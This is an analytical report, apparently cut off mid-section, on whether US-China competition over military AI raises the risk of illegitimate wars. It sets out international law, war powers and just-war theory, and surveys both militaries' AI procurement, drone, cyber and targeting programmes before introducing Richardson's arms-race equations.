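# Military AI Competition Between the United States and China and the Risk of Illegitimate Wars

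## What makes a war illegitimate

The United States and China are each building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and each government fears falling too far behind the other to catch up. They worry more about what may follow today's weapons than about the weapons themselves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence, which the Trump administration shortens to "SI", is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. A state that had either one well before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position.

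Judging whether competition over military AI could make illegitimate wars more likely requires a standard, because fighting a war is not always wrong. Poland, for example, did nothing wrong by resisting the German invasion of 1939. People who call a war illegitimate usually mean that it breaks international law, that the government that began it lacked authority under its own constitution, or that it has no just cause. A war that fails any one of these tests is illegitimate in that respect, but it may pass the others, so it helps to specify which test it fails. Raids and sabotage can draw the same objections without being wars. The wider term "illegitimate military use" covers them, as well as unlawful conduct within a war.

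All three tests concern the decision to fight. Lawyers call the rules on that decision *jus ad bellum* and distinguish them from *jus in bello*, the rules on how armies fight. An aggressor whose pilots spare every civilian is still an aggressor, and a country defending itself can still commit war crimes. So if AI makes targeting more accurate, as its military advocates promise, it will improve how armies fight without making the decision to fight any more legitimate.

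### International law

The central rule is Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter, which requires member states to refrain from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force under Article 42 once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. States may also defend themselves under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures and provided that they report to it immediately. Customary law also requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. Neither exception covers using force to punish a bad government, arrest leaders accused of crimes or keep a technological lead.

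The Charter's rule applies to the use of force, whether or not a state calls its campaign a war. The United Nations General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), also known as Resolution 3314, likewise classes invasion, bombardment, the blockade of ports and attacks on another state's armed forces as aggression, even if no one has declared war. The first use of force in breach of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression, although the Security Council may decide that the act was not grave enough. No political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression. The resolution does not bind states by itself, since the Assembly offered it to the Council as guidance. Its list gained legal weight in 2010, when the parties to the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, copied it into a new Article 8 bis on the crime of aggression.

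The crime of aggression covers only some illegal uses of force. Only someone able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it, which excludes drone operators and software engineers. The act's "character, gravity and scale" must also make it a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter. A small raid, or an attack based on a doubtful but honest claim of self-defence, probably does not qualify.

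The International Criminal Court cannot try American or Chinese leaders for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. Neither country has joined the Rome Statute, and Article 15 bis(5) bars the court from trying aggression by a non-party's nationals or on its territory, even where the victim is a member. Both countries could veto a referral of their own leaders, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on peaceful settlement. In *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), the Assembly of States Parties counted 49 ratifications of the aggression amendments among 125 member states, and no aggression investigations so far. Five governments, including Germany's, had proposed letting the court act whenever either the victim's state or the accused's had accepted the amendments, which would expose the leaders of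 non-parties to prosecution. The Assembly postponed the proposal to a special session in 2029.

Prosecution in national courts remains possible. According to crimeofaggression.info's *Frequently asked questions*, a guide for governments considering ratification, Austria, the Netherlands and at least seven other states claim universal jurisdiction over aggression. However, the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2002 that heads of state and government and foreign ministers are immune from other countries' criminal courts while in office. For the United States and China, the law of aggression therefore carries little threat of prison, but it is a public standard by which allies, neutrals and their own officials can judge them.

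### Domestic authority

Whether a war is legal under the UN Charter does not depend on who inside a government decides to fight it. Each country's constitution determines who may decide, and in the United States the answer depends almost entirely on whether the action counts as a "war", a term that matters little in international law.

Article I, Section 8 of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to "declare War". The Congressional Research Service (2024) calls the clause's interpretation "complex and evolving". According to Ramsey and Vladeck's *Declare War Clause*, most lawyers accept that presidents may use force that Congress has authorised and may repel sudden attacks, but may not start wars on their own authority. A minority, most notably the law professor John Yoo, reads the clause as only a power to issue formal proclamations. Ramsey replies that eighteenth-century writers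 such as Vattel and Blackstone spoke of "declaring" war by action as well as in words, and that Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defined war broadly enough to include small fights. On that reading, even a limited attack on a foreign state needs Congress's approval. Presidents have nonetheless used force without a vote, as Truman did in Korea, George H. W. Bush in Panama and Obama in Libya, and modern courts have generally avoided ruling on such cases.

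Congress tried to reclaim its power over war in the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), passed over President Nixon's veto. Section 2(c) allows a president to send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. He must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Section 8(d) says the resolution gives the president no authority he would otherwise lack. *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, therefore finds the text hard to reconcile with the view, sometimes taken by presidents' defenders, that a president may use force for 60 days without any other authority. Vladeck still thinks the law has failed in practice, partly because Congress never defined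 "hostilities", which matters a good deal for strikes without pilots or soldiers.

The executive branch applies a looser test. Before the 2018 strikes on Syria, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, advised that the president could order them because he had reasonably found them to be in the national interest and because the expected fighting would not amount to a war "in the constitutional sense". Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* explains that the office decides whether fighting amounts to a war by its expected "nature, scope, and duration". Neither Congress nor the courts have endorsed the test or made a serious effort to overturn it. Nearly every American military action since 1945 had proper authority under the executive branch's test, but many lacked it under stricter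 standards.

On paper, China's legislature has at least as much power over war as the US Congress. Under the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the National People's Congress decides questions of war and peace. Between its sessions, the Standing Committee may decide on a state of war if another country attacks or if a common-defence treaty requires it, and the state president then proclaims it. The Central Military Commission directs the armed forces and answers to the legislature.

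In practice, the Communist Party commands the military. The Party's Central Military Commission has essentially the same members as the state's, and the Party claims absolute leadership over the People's Liberation Army in its charter. Xi Jinping chairs both commissions and heads the Party. Deng Xiaoping and the Party leadership made the decision to invade Vietnam in 1979. The domestic test is therefore less informative for China than for the United States, because a Chinese war could meet every formal requirement through a vote whose result nobody doubted beforehand.

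### Just cause

Philosophers and theologians judged wars long before the UN Charter. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that a just war requires proper authority, a just cause and a right intention. Later writers added that war must be a last resort, have a reasonable prospect of success and not do harm out of proportion to the good it achieves.

Michael Walzer gave just war theory its best-known modern form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He starts from what he calls the legalist paradigm, which stays close to the UN Charter. Under this paradigm, states have rights to territory and political independence, which ultimately rest on the rights of their people. Aggression violates those rights, and war can be justified only as a response to aggression. Walzer then loosens the rule to let a state strike first under a sufficiently grave threat, support a people fighting for its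 independence, counter another power's intervention in a civil war, or intervene to stop massacre or enslavement. He does not allow war to preserve the balance of power.

Walzer also holds that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, because their leaders are responsible for whether the war is just. Jeff McMahan rejects that view in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that a person becomes liable to attack by being responsible for a wrongful threat. A guard who draws a gun on an armed robber poses no wrongful threat, so the robber has no right to shoot him in self-defence. For the same reason, soldiers who resist an invasion keep their right not to be killed by the invaders. On McMahan's view, soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong each time they kill a defender, even if they follow every rule of conduct.

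Walzer replied that McMahan had described what responsibility in war would look like if war were a peacetime activity. Cases about robbers and guards leave out the coercion, large groups and poor information under which soldiers act. The reply has force as a defence of existing law, and McMahan concedes much of it. Both armies normally believe that they are in the right, so a law that allowed only the just side to kill would restrain neither. But McMahan seems right that these conditions can excuse a soldier for fighting in an unjust war without making it permissible, since a conscript who deserves leniency must have done something that needs excusing. The dispute bears on AI because it determines the moral value of a soldier's refusal to fight. If McMahan is right, people who refuse to fight an unjust war are doing what they ought to do.

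A war can be illegal but just. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without a Security Council mandate, and no NATO member had been attacked. An independent international commission concluded the next year that the campaign was illegal but legitimate, because diplomatic options had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The campaign's authority under American law was also doubtful, since the House of Representatives tied 213 to 213 on a resolution of support and the bombing lasted 78 days. Congress did vote for the 2003 Iraq war, but the Security Council did not. A war can also be lawful but unjust, as when a government massacring its own citizens uses its right of self-defence against foreign forces that come to rescue them without the Council's permission.

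### Striking first

A pre-emptive attack targets an enemy believed to be about to strike. A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack is imminent. Politicians often blur the two, usually by calling a preventive war "pre-emptive".

The classic legal standard for self-defence comes from a dispute over an 1837 raid. That December, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, seized the steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying rebels in Canada, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing excessive. The British envoy accepted this standard the following year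 but insisted that the raid had met it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the right to use force against an imminent attack survived the UN Charter of 1945. Strict readers of Article 51 conclude from the words "if an armed attack occurs" that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others stress that the article preserves an "inherent" right, which as understood in 1841 covered imminent attacks. In 2004, a panel reporting to the UN Secretary-General accepted the right against imminent threats but rejected it against more distant ones, which it wanted states to bring to the Security Council. The United States had argued in its 2002 national security strategy for a looser idea of imminence, adapted to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Some government lawyers have since judged imminence by asking whether the defender is facing its last chance to act effectively, but even this test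 assumes that someone is actually planning an attack.

Walzer's moral test is somewhat looser than Webster's. He requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. He judges that Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt met this test. A further difficulty with preventive war, according to McMahan, is that the soldiers it kills may not yet have done anything that makes them liable to attack. Training a powerful AI model does not in itself show that a country intends or is preparing to attack, so a war to stop the training would be preventive unless there were separate evidence of a coming strike.

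### Three hard cases

Suppose the United States sent drones and ground robots, with no soldiers, to seize a foreign president whom an American court had indicted. The raid would fairly clearly violate international law. The General Assembly's list of acts of aggression includes "the use of any weapons" against another state's territory and does not require that a human cross the border. The indictment would not justify the raid as self-defense, because an indictment is not an armed attack.

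Domestic authority is a separate question. The Office of Legal Counsel considered a manned version of the case in December 2025, shortly before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* recounts that the office's lawyers acknowledged that "boots on the ground" are the kind of force most likely to require congressional approval, since troops are hard to withdraw and their presence can escalate the fighting. The lawyers also weighed American casualties, and thought that losing the entire strike force would probably still not make the operation a war in the constitutional sense. If machines replaced the troops, both considerations would almost disappear, though the target country would suffer the same attack. The America First Policy Institute's *Military Action and Venezuela* defends the actual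 operation as an arrest rather than an act of war, an argument that would apply at least as well to robots. Under Ramsey's reading of the Constitution, the robot raid would still need congressional approval because it is a hostile attack on a foreign state. The Office of Legal Counsel reached no definite conclusion on international law, according to KION, a Californian broadcaster. Walzer's exceptions would give the raid a just cause only if it stopped something like a massacre.

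Sabotage of a rival's data centre is harder to classify because its legal status depends on the method. A missile strike is plainly a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial study of how existing law applies online, assesses a cyberattack by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. Its experts agreed that Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack. A cyberattack that burned out a hall of processors looks much like Stuxnet, but one that corrupted a model's training run might count only as a breach of sovereignty or as unlawful interference.

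The distinction between an armed attack and a lesser use of force is dangerous because governments draw it in different places. In 1986 the International Court of Justice limited the right of self-defence to the gravest forms of force, but American officials have long maintained that any illegal use of force can trigger it. One side could therefore do something that it considers a minor wrong but the other considers a lawful ground for war. An American president could probably order the sabotage of a rival's data centre as covert action, which requires a written finding and notice to the congressional intelligence committees but no vote. Whether the sabotage has a just cause depends on what the data centre is for, and on whether a rival's growing power can ever count as a threat that justifies force.

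Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on force would apply to an attack on Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as a Chinese province left over from an unfinished civil war. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter restrains states in their "international relations", and Article 2(7) bars the United Nations from intervening in essentially domestic matters, so on this view force against Taiwan would be an internal affair. Only about a dozen states recognise the government in Taipei. Opponents of this view answer that the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, which has its own territory, population, army and elected government. They also note that the General Assembly defined aggression "without prejudice to questions of recognition" or UN membership, and that in 1970 it forbade force across lines of demarcation such as armistice lines. James Crawford, a leading authority on statehood, thought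 Taiwan was not a state, chiefly because it had never clearly claimed to be one separate from China, but he still held that the Charter protected its people from conquest. On his reasoning, Beijing's argument looks weak even if Taiwan is not a state. No court has ruled on the question.

Chinese law already authorizes the use of force against Taiwan. *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the 2005 Anti-Secession Law as Beijing's legal basis for forcing unification. Article 8, in the CSIS translation, calls for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major incidents occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission make the decision and then "promptly report" to the legislature's Standing Committee,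 so the legislature, which passed the law in 2005, does not need to vote again.

Beijing bases its claim to just cause on territorial integrity. Zhu Rongji, then premier, cited Abraham Lincoln's war for the Union when he visited Washington in 1999. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since the Southern states had belonged to the Union and voted in its elections until they left, whereas Taiwan has never been part of the People's Republic. Walzer argues that aggression is wrong because it destroys a political life that people have made for themselves, and an invasion of Taiwan would do that to 23 million people, whatever their state is called.

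An American war in Taiwan's defence would also raise legal problems. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an attack on "a Member of the United Nations", which Taiwan is not. South Korea was not a member in 1950 either, but the Security Council recommended helping it while the Soviet delegate was boycotting the meetings. China would be there to veto a similar resolution on Taiwan. Many lawyers would rely instead on a customary right of self-defence that also protects non-members. In American law, the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 leaves the response to the president and Congress together and authorises no war. Unless China hit American forces first, the president would therefore need a vote in Congress before fighting, on most readings of the Constitution, even for a cause that is just according to Walzer's theory.

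## What the American and Chinese militaries are building with AI

The American and Chinese militaries both prepare for a war over Taiwan more than for almost any other, and this shapes what they want from AI. Chinese planners want to find American ships and submarines before they come close enough to help the island. American planners want enough cheap drones to sink an invasion fleet in the strait. Much of the software on both sides only sorts information or gives advice. This includes decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or plans to humans, who decide. Both countries are also developing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

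### Doctrine and strategy

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in three stages. "Mechanisation" means modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, "informatisation" means connecting them through networks and data, and "intelligentisation" means adding AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, connects "intelligentized" warfare to an older theory called system destruction. Under this theory, the PLA would paralyse an enemy's forces by hitting the sensors, communication links and command posts that let them work together, instead of wearing them down unit by unit. AI is supposed to find those weak points and help direct weapons at them faster than people could.

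Chinese leaders also want advice from AI because they do not trust their own officers. For about a decade, military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, grasp their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think these weaknesses make decision-support systems especially attractive to the PLA. The weaknesses probably also make the systems more dangerous there, since an officer who cannot judge a battle is unlikely to notice when the software's assessment is wrong.

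Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, set out the current American strategy in January 2026. He called for an "AI-first" military, told officials to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He also named seven lead projects, including Swarm Forge, in which combat units and engineers try out ways of fighting with and against AI-controlled weapons. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to help run battles, from the first plan to the strike. A third, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence about an enemy into new weapons within hours instead of years.

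The strategy depends on private companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between these companies and the military, based on records that its publisher, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Sina, *美国防部与7家AI公司达成协议*, 2026). Anthropic was not included because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials were close to replacing Anthropic's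 models on all classified work and had begun to deploy versions of frontier models (the most capable available) tuned for military use.

### Intelligence, targeting and command

Much of the best public evidence about Chinese plans comes from notices the PLA publishes to find suppliers. Probasco and colleagues collected notices from 2023 and 2024, then used keywords and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 that concerned AI, which the model also translated. The researchers read a large share of these and checked the Chinese originals of those that dealt with command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. They set aside most notices about robots and vehicles for later papers. Because many notices were too vague to classify or covered several tasks, the researchers did not count them by type, so they describe where requests clustered but give no proportions.

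Some of the PLA's requests concern politics more than combat. It sought systems to forecast unrest or international tensions from news, social media and business data, and at least one request was for help planning the military response to "major international and domestic events". The PLA also sought tools for psychological warfare. One notice described a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages, with software to swap faces and generate scenes. Another was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet.

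The targeting requests mostly cover finding, locating and tracking a target, the early steps of an attack. At sea, the PLA wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, produce three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and help torpedoes home in. For space, it wanted algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits precisely and tools to interfere with their signals. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is concentrating on American strengths, since the US Navy's submarines are quieter than China's and American forces rely heavily on satellites. The inference is reasonable for submarines but weaker for space, because those notices were short and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object under observation.

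Most of the projects were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months. The researchers infer that the PLA is experimenting widely and expects many experiments to fail. The notices do not include major weapons programmes. A notice seeking software that recognises submarines also does not prove that the software was built.

American forces are further along in this area. Their main targeting system, Maven, has already supported combat operations, and Pentagon staff have had access to commercial chatbots through an official platform, GenAI.mil, since December 2025. No public evidence shows a Chinese equivalent of Maven in use on a similar scale, although the PLA would have good reason to hide one.

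### Commercial models in the Chinese military

The PLA can use China's best language models without building its own, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights. The weights are the numerical values a model learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. A military can do this on a network with no internet connection, without the developer knowing.

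*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of notices over six months in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek. Private firms won most of these contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose servers run mainly on Huawei's chips. These notices are a small share of the total, since the procurement site carries about 25,000 each day. But the models have influential supporters, including a senior engineer at the institute that designed the J-15 and J-35 fighters, who said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

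Chinese military researchers have also published doubts. Experts at an army academy found that DeepSeek's R1 model was too big for small drones, while the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others complained that tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions. These criticisms deserve some weight because the critics belong to the institutions that would use the models and have little reason to understate what Chinese AI can do.

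In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published newer records. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), one January notice was for servers to support an "intelligent command information system" with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A May request for comments listed both model families, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax. All were to run on an isolated military network, where staff would use them to write software and build AI agents. The committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what was discussed.

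Chinese military researchers have also used American models to train their own systems, often through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including a collection from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which handles intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They nonetheless had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks. Researchers at a university with close ties to the arms industry used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for software that monitors social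 media.

China's government rejects the American accusations and says that US firms use similar methods. Distillation is a standard technique, and the published accounts of two of the most clearly military examples, an image model for drones and a target-recognition model for ships and submarines, do not indicate that the original model was American. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also cheap, fairly weak models. The papers show that Chinese military researchers use American AI when it is convenient, but are poor evidence that the PLA depends on it. If American companies cut off all access, the researchers could use DeepSeek for most of this work.

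### Drones and the Autonomous Warfare Command

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft built to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Parades reveal little about the software inside the hardware, but the PLA's procurement notices reveal slightly more. Probasco and colleagues describe one notice in which the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In other notices, it sought communication networks for swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other. A 2024 paper from the National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image model so that a drone could keep navigating and assist with targeting after losing contact with its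 operator.

The United States has similar projects, whose names are more public. Anduril and General Atomics are flying prototypes of an uncrewed jet meant to accompany Air Force fighters. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, launched Replicator, which was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but by most accounts delivered hundreds. Hegseth followed it with a billion-dollar programme that aims to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027.

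On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, set out the plan in a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They want a commander nominated by 7 January 2027 and the command ready to begin operating by 1 October. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making weapons that cost the enemy more to stop than they cost to build.

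A new combatant command of this kind needs a law, and West and Strasiser plan to consult Congress by the end of December. They add that if Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could therefore build much of the command before Congress votes on it. Lawmakers may then have little say over how the country's drone forces take shape, though this is still far from fighting a war without Congress.

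The project's funding is less certain than its schedule. Oliverio (2026) reported in October, in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, that Hegseth wants $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. He hopes to get it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had already said that if Congress refused a wider $350 billion reconciliation package, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect funding for the drones, according to Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*.

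### Cyber operations and logistics

AI is changing cyber operations faster than physical combat, because the attacker's tools and targets are both already software. The PLA has asked for systems that lure intruders into decoy networks and trace attacks to their source. It has also asked for AI to stress-test encryption, including a cipher that Japan's government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the PLA wants to read old intercepted messages. The most openly offensive request dates from July 2026, when the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where staff practise attacks. IANS reports that the model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used the model.

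In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic did not say whether the group belonged to the PLA. US Cyber Command publishes very little about its own offensive tools, so outsiders know more about Chinese attacks on American networks than about American attacks on Chinese ones.

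AI for logistics gets less attention, although armies often run short of spare parts and fuel. The US Air Force uses software from the company C3 AI to predict when aircraft parts will fail, so that crews can replace them beforehand. The PLA has requested a system based on DeepSeek or Qwen that would draft and check medical records and help doctors make decisions. In a war over Taiwan, China would have to move supplies across the strait and the United States would have to move them across the Pacific. Better logistics might persuade either government that it could sustain the fight.

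### How the two sides compare

American companies have the best frontier models, but their lead is short. When Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber operations, CAISI compared it with an Anthropic model that was four months old. By September a newer Zhipu model could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that a safe American lead of six months "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Their own example still implies a lead of about five months, and American companies also have stronger unreleased models.

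The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that what Chinese models can do matters more than how far they trail American ones. This seems right for military purposes, because a model that can break into a port's computers is dangerous even if the United States has a better one. A military that uses last year's model well may also beat one that is still testing this year's.

The American lead is much larger in chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only one site in each country, so it does not measure national totals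 or how much computing capacity either military can use.

How much the chip shortage hurts the PLA depends on the task. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, but a drone that recognises ships needs only a small model on a small chip, so the shortage will hardly hold back such drones. Running large numbers of AI agents to plan a campaign or probe enemy networks would take far more computing power. The PLA evidently feels some constraint, because, according to Probasco and colleagues, some of its notices request Nvidia and AMD chips, as well as models trained on American hardware.

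China has the advantage in making drones. DJI, based in Shenzhen, sells most of the world's commercial drones, and Chinese factories supply many of the motors, batteries and cameras used by manufacturers in other countries, including Russia and Ukraine. American police forces and farmers relied on DJI so heavily that Washington did not restrict new foreign models and components until December 2025. A commercial factory would need time to switch to military drones, because these must resist jamming and carry explosives. But in a long war that used up thousands of drones a day, China could probably replace its losses much faster than the United States could.

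The United States has far more combat experience. American forces used AI in real operations in 2026, while China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But experience helps only if a military learns from it, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* praises the performance of American troops in 2026 but criticises the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in training and doctrine. Meanwhile, the PLA is studying other countries' wars, and in some of its notices it requests software to translate Ukrainian documents.

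### What open sources cannot show

Almost all public information about the PLA's AI concerns what it has asked for or what its researchers have written. Outsiders cannot learn from this how many systems work, which units have them, or how they would perform against an enemy that jams signals and plants false data. Even basic facts can be hard to confirm. In 2025, Reuters reviewed tenders collected by Jamestown but could not verify all of them, according to BusinessWorld.

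The published notices are also a biased sample. The PLA posts them partly to attract companies that have never worked with it, so they overrepresent small commercial projects. The most important programmes presumably go to established arms makers in secret. Academic papers, by contrast, tend to overstate progress, because researchers gain by presenting a laboratory result as a military breakthrough. The House committees had access to classified briefings, but their chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models and had reason to choose alarming examples.

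Chinese analysts probably have an easier task, since Congress debates American budgets in public and Hegseth announces new commands in speeches. But they cannot see the classified versions of American models or the rules that govern their use either. Analysts can count ships and missile silos in satellite photographs, but they cannot tell from a photograph what a drone's software can do, and two drones that look identical may differ enormously. Each government therefore has to guess, and military planners usually guess pessimistically.

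### Is this an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and now works at CNAS, calls the rivalry an "adoption competition" rather than an "arms race". In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI accounted for only about 1% of the US defence budget, too little for a spending race. Both countries can obtain good AI, so he expects the advantage to go to the military whose culture lets it work out how to use it. He compares AI with tanks and aircraft, where finding the best uses mattered more than having the machines first. The fall of France in 1940 fits his argument. The French army had about as many tanks as the German army, and many were better, but it spread most of them thinly among its infantry.

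Scharre's figure of 1% was about right when he gave it. The Pentagon had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget year, out of roughly $1 trillion. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets out a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion. The $50 billion that Hegseth wants for drones and robots would be 4% to 5% of that if the Pentagon spent it in a single year, but spending it might well take longer, and Congress may not provide it. Much of a drone's price also pays for its body, motors and explosives. So 1% may still be a fair estimate for AI alone, but it is probably too low for AI plus the weapons it will control. Nobody can make the same calculation for China, because its official defence budget of about $246 billion in 2025 included no figure for AI.

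Defence budgets are a poor guide to the scale of military AI development. American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and models, and the Pentagon benefits from that spending through contracts worth a few hundred million. Nuclear weapons and battleships, by contrast, had no civilian customers to pay for most of their development.

A better test of an arms race is whether each side's build-up responds to the other's, and a good deal of evidence suggests that it does. The PLA is seeking ways to find American submarines and blind American satellites. Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Washington restricted chip exports partly to slow the PLA down, and the PLA's suppliers turned to Huawei. Senate appropriators listed China first among the threats justifying their bill, which added money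 for drones.

Some of the build-up would have happened anyway. Any competent general who watched the war in Ukraine would want more drones, whatever the rival was doing, and the PLA is buying some of its technology to monitor Tibetans and its own soldiers. A notice for sonar software also tells us little about whether China is racing to build AGI. "Arms race" seems a fair name for the competition in drones and in the means of finding and destroying them. Scharre's term is still more accurate for language models and decision-support systems, because both militaries have access to better software than they know how to use.

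Scharre fears a different kind of race, in which militaries compete on speed. He cites Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions that were faster than human ones but worse. Such a race could be intense without noticeably raising military spending, because removing a human check from a targeting system costs almost nothing.

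## How arms races work and when they end in war

The standard mathematical model of an arms race comes from the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson. His *Arms and Insecurity*, published posthumously in 1960, describes two countries that each arm in response to the other.

### Richardson's equations

Let x be the first country's level of arms and y the second's. Richardson wrote:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

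dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arsenal grows. In the first equation, ky is the country's reaction to its rival's weapons, so a nervous government has a high k. The term ax is the slowing effect of cost and weariness, which increases with the size of the arsenal. The constant g covers every reason to arm that does not depend on the rival's weapons, such as a territorial claim. Richardson called it "grievance", and it can be negative between countries on good terms. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

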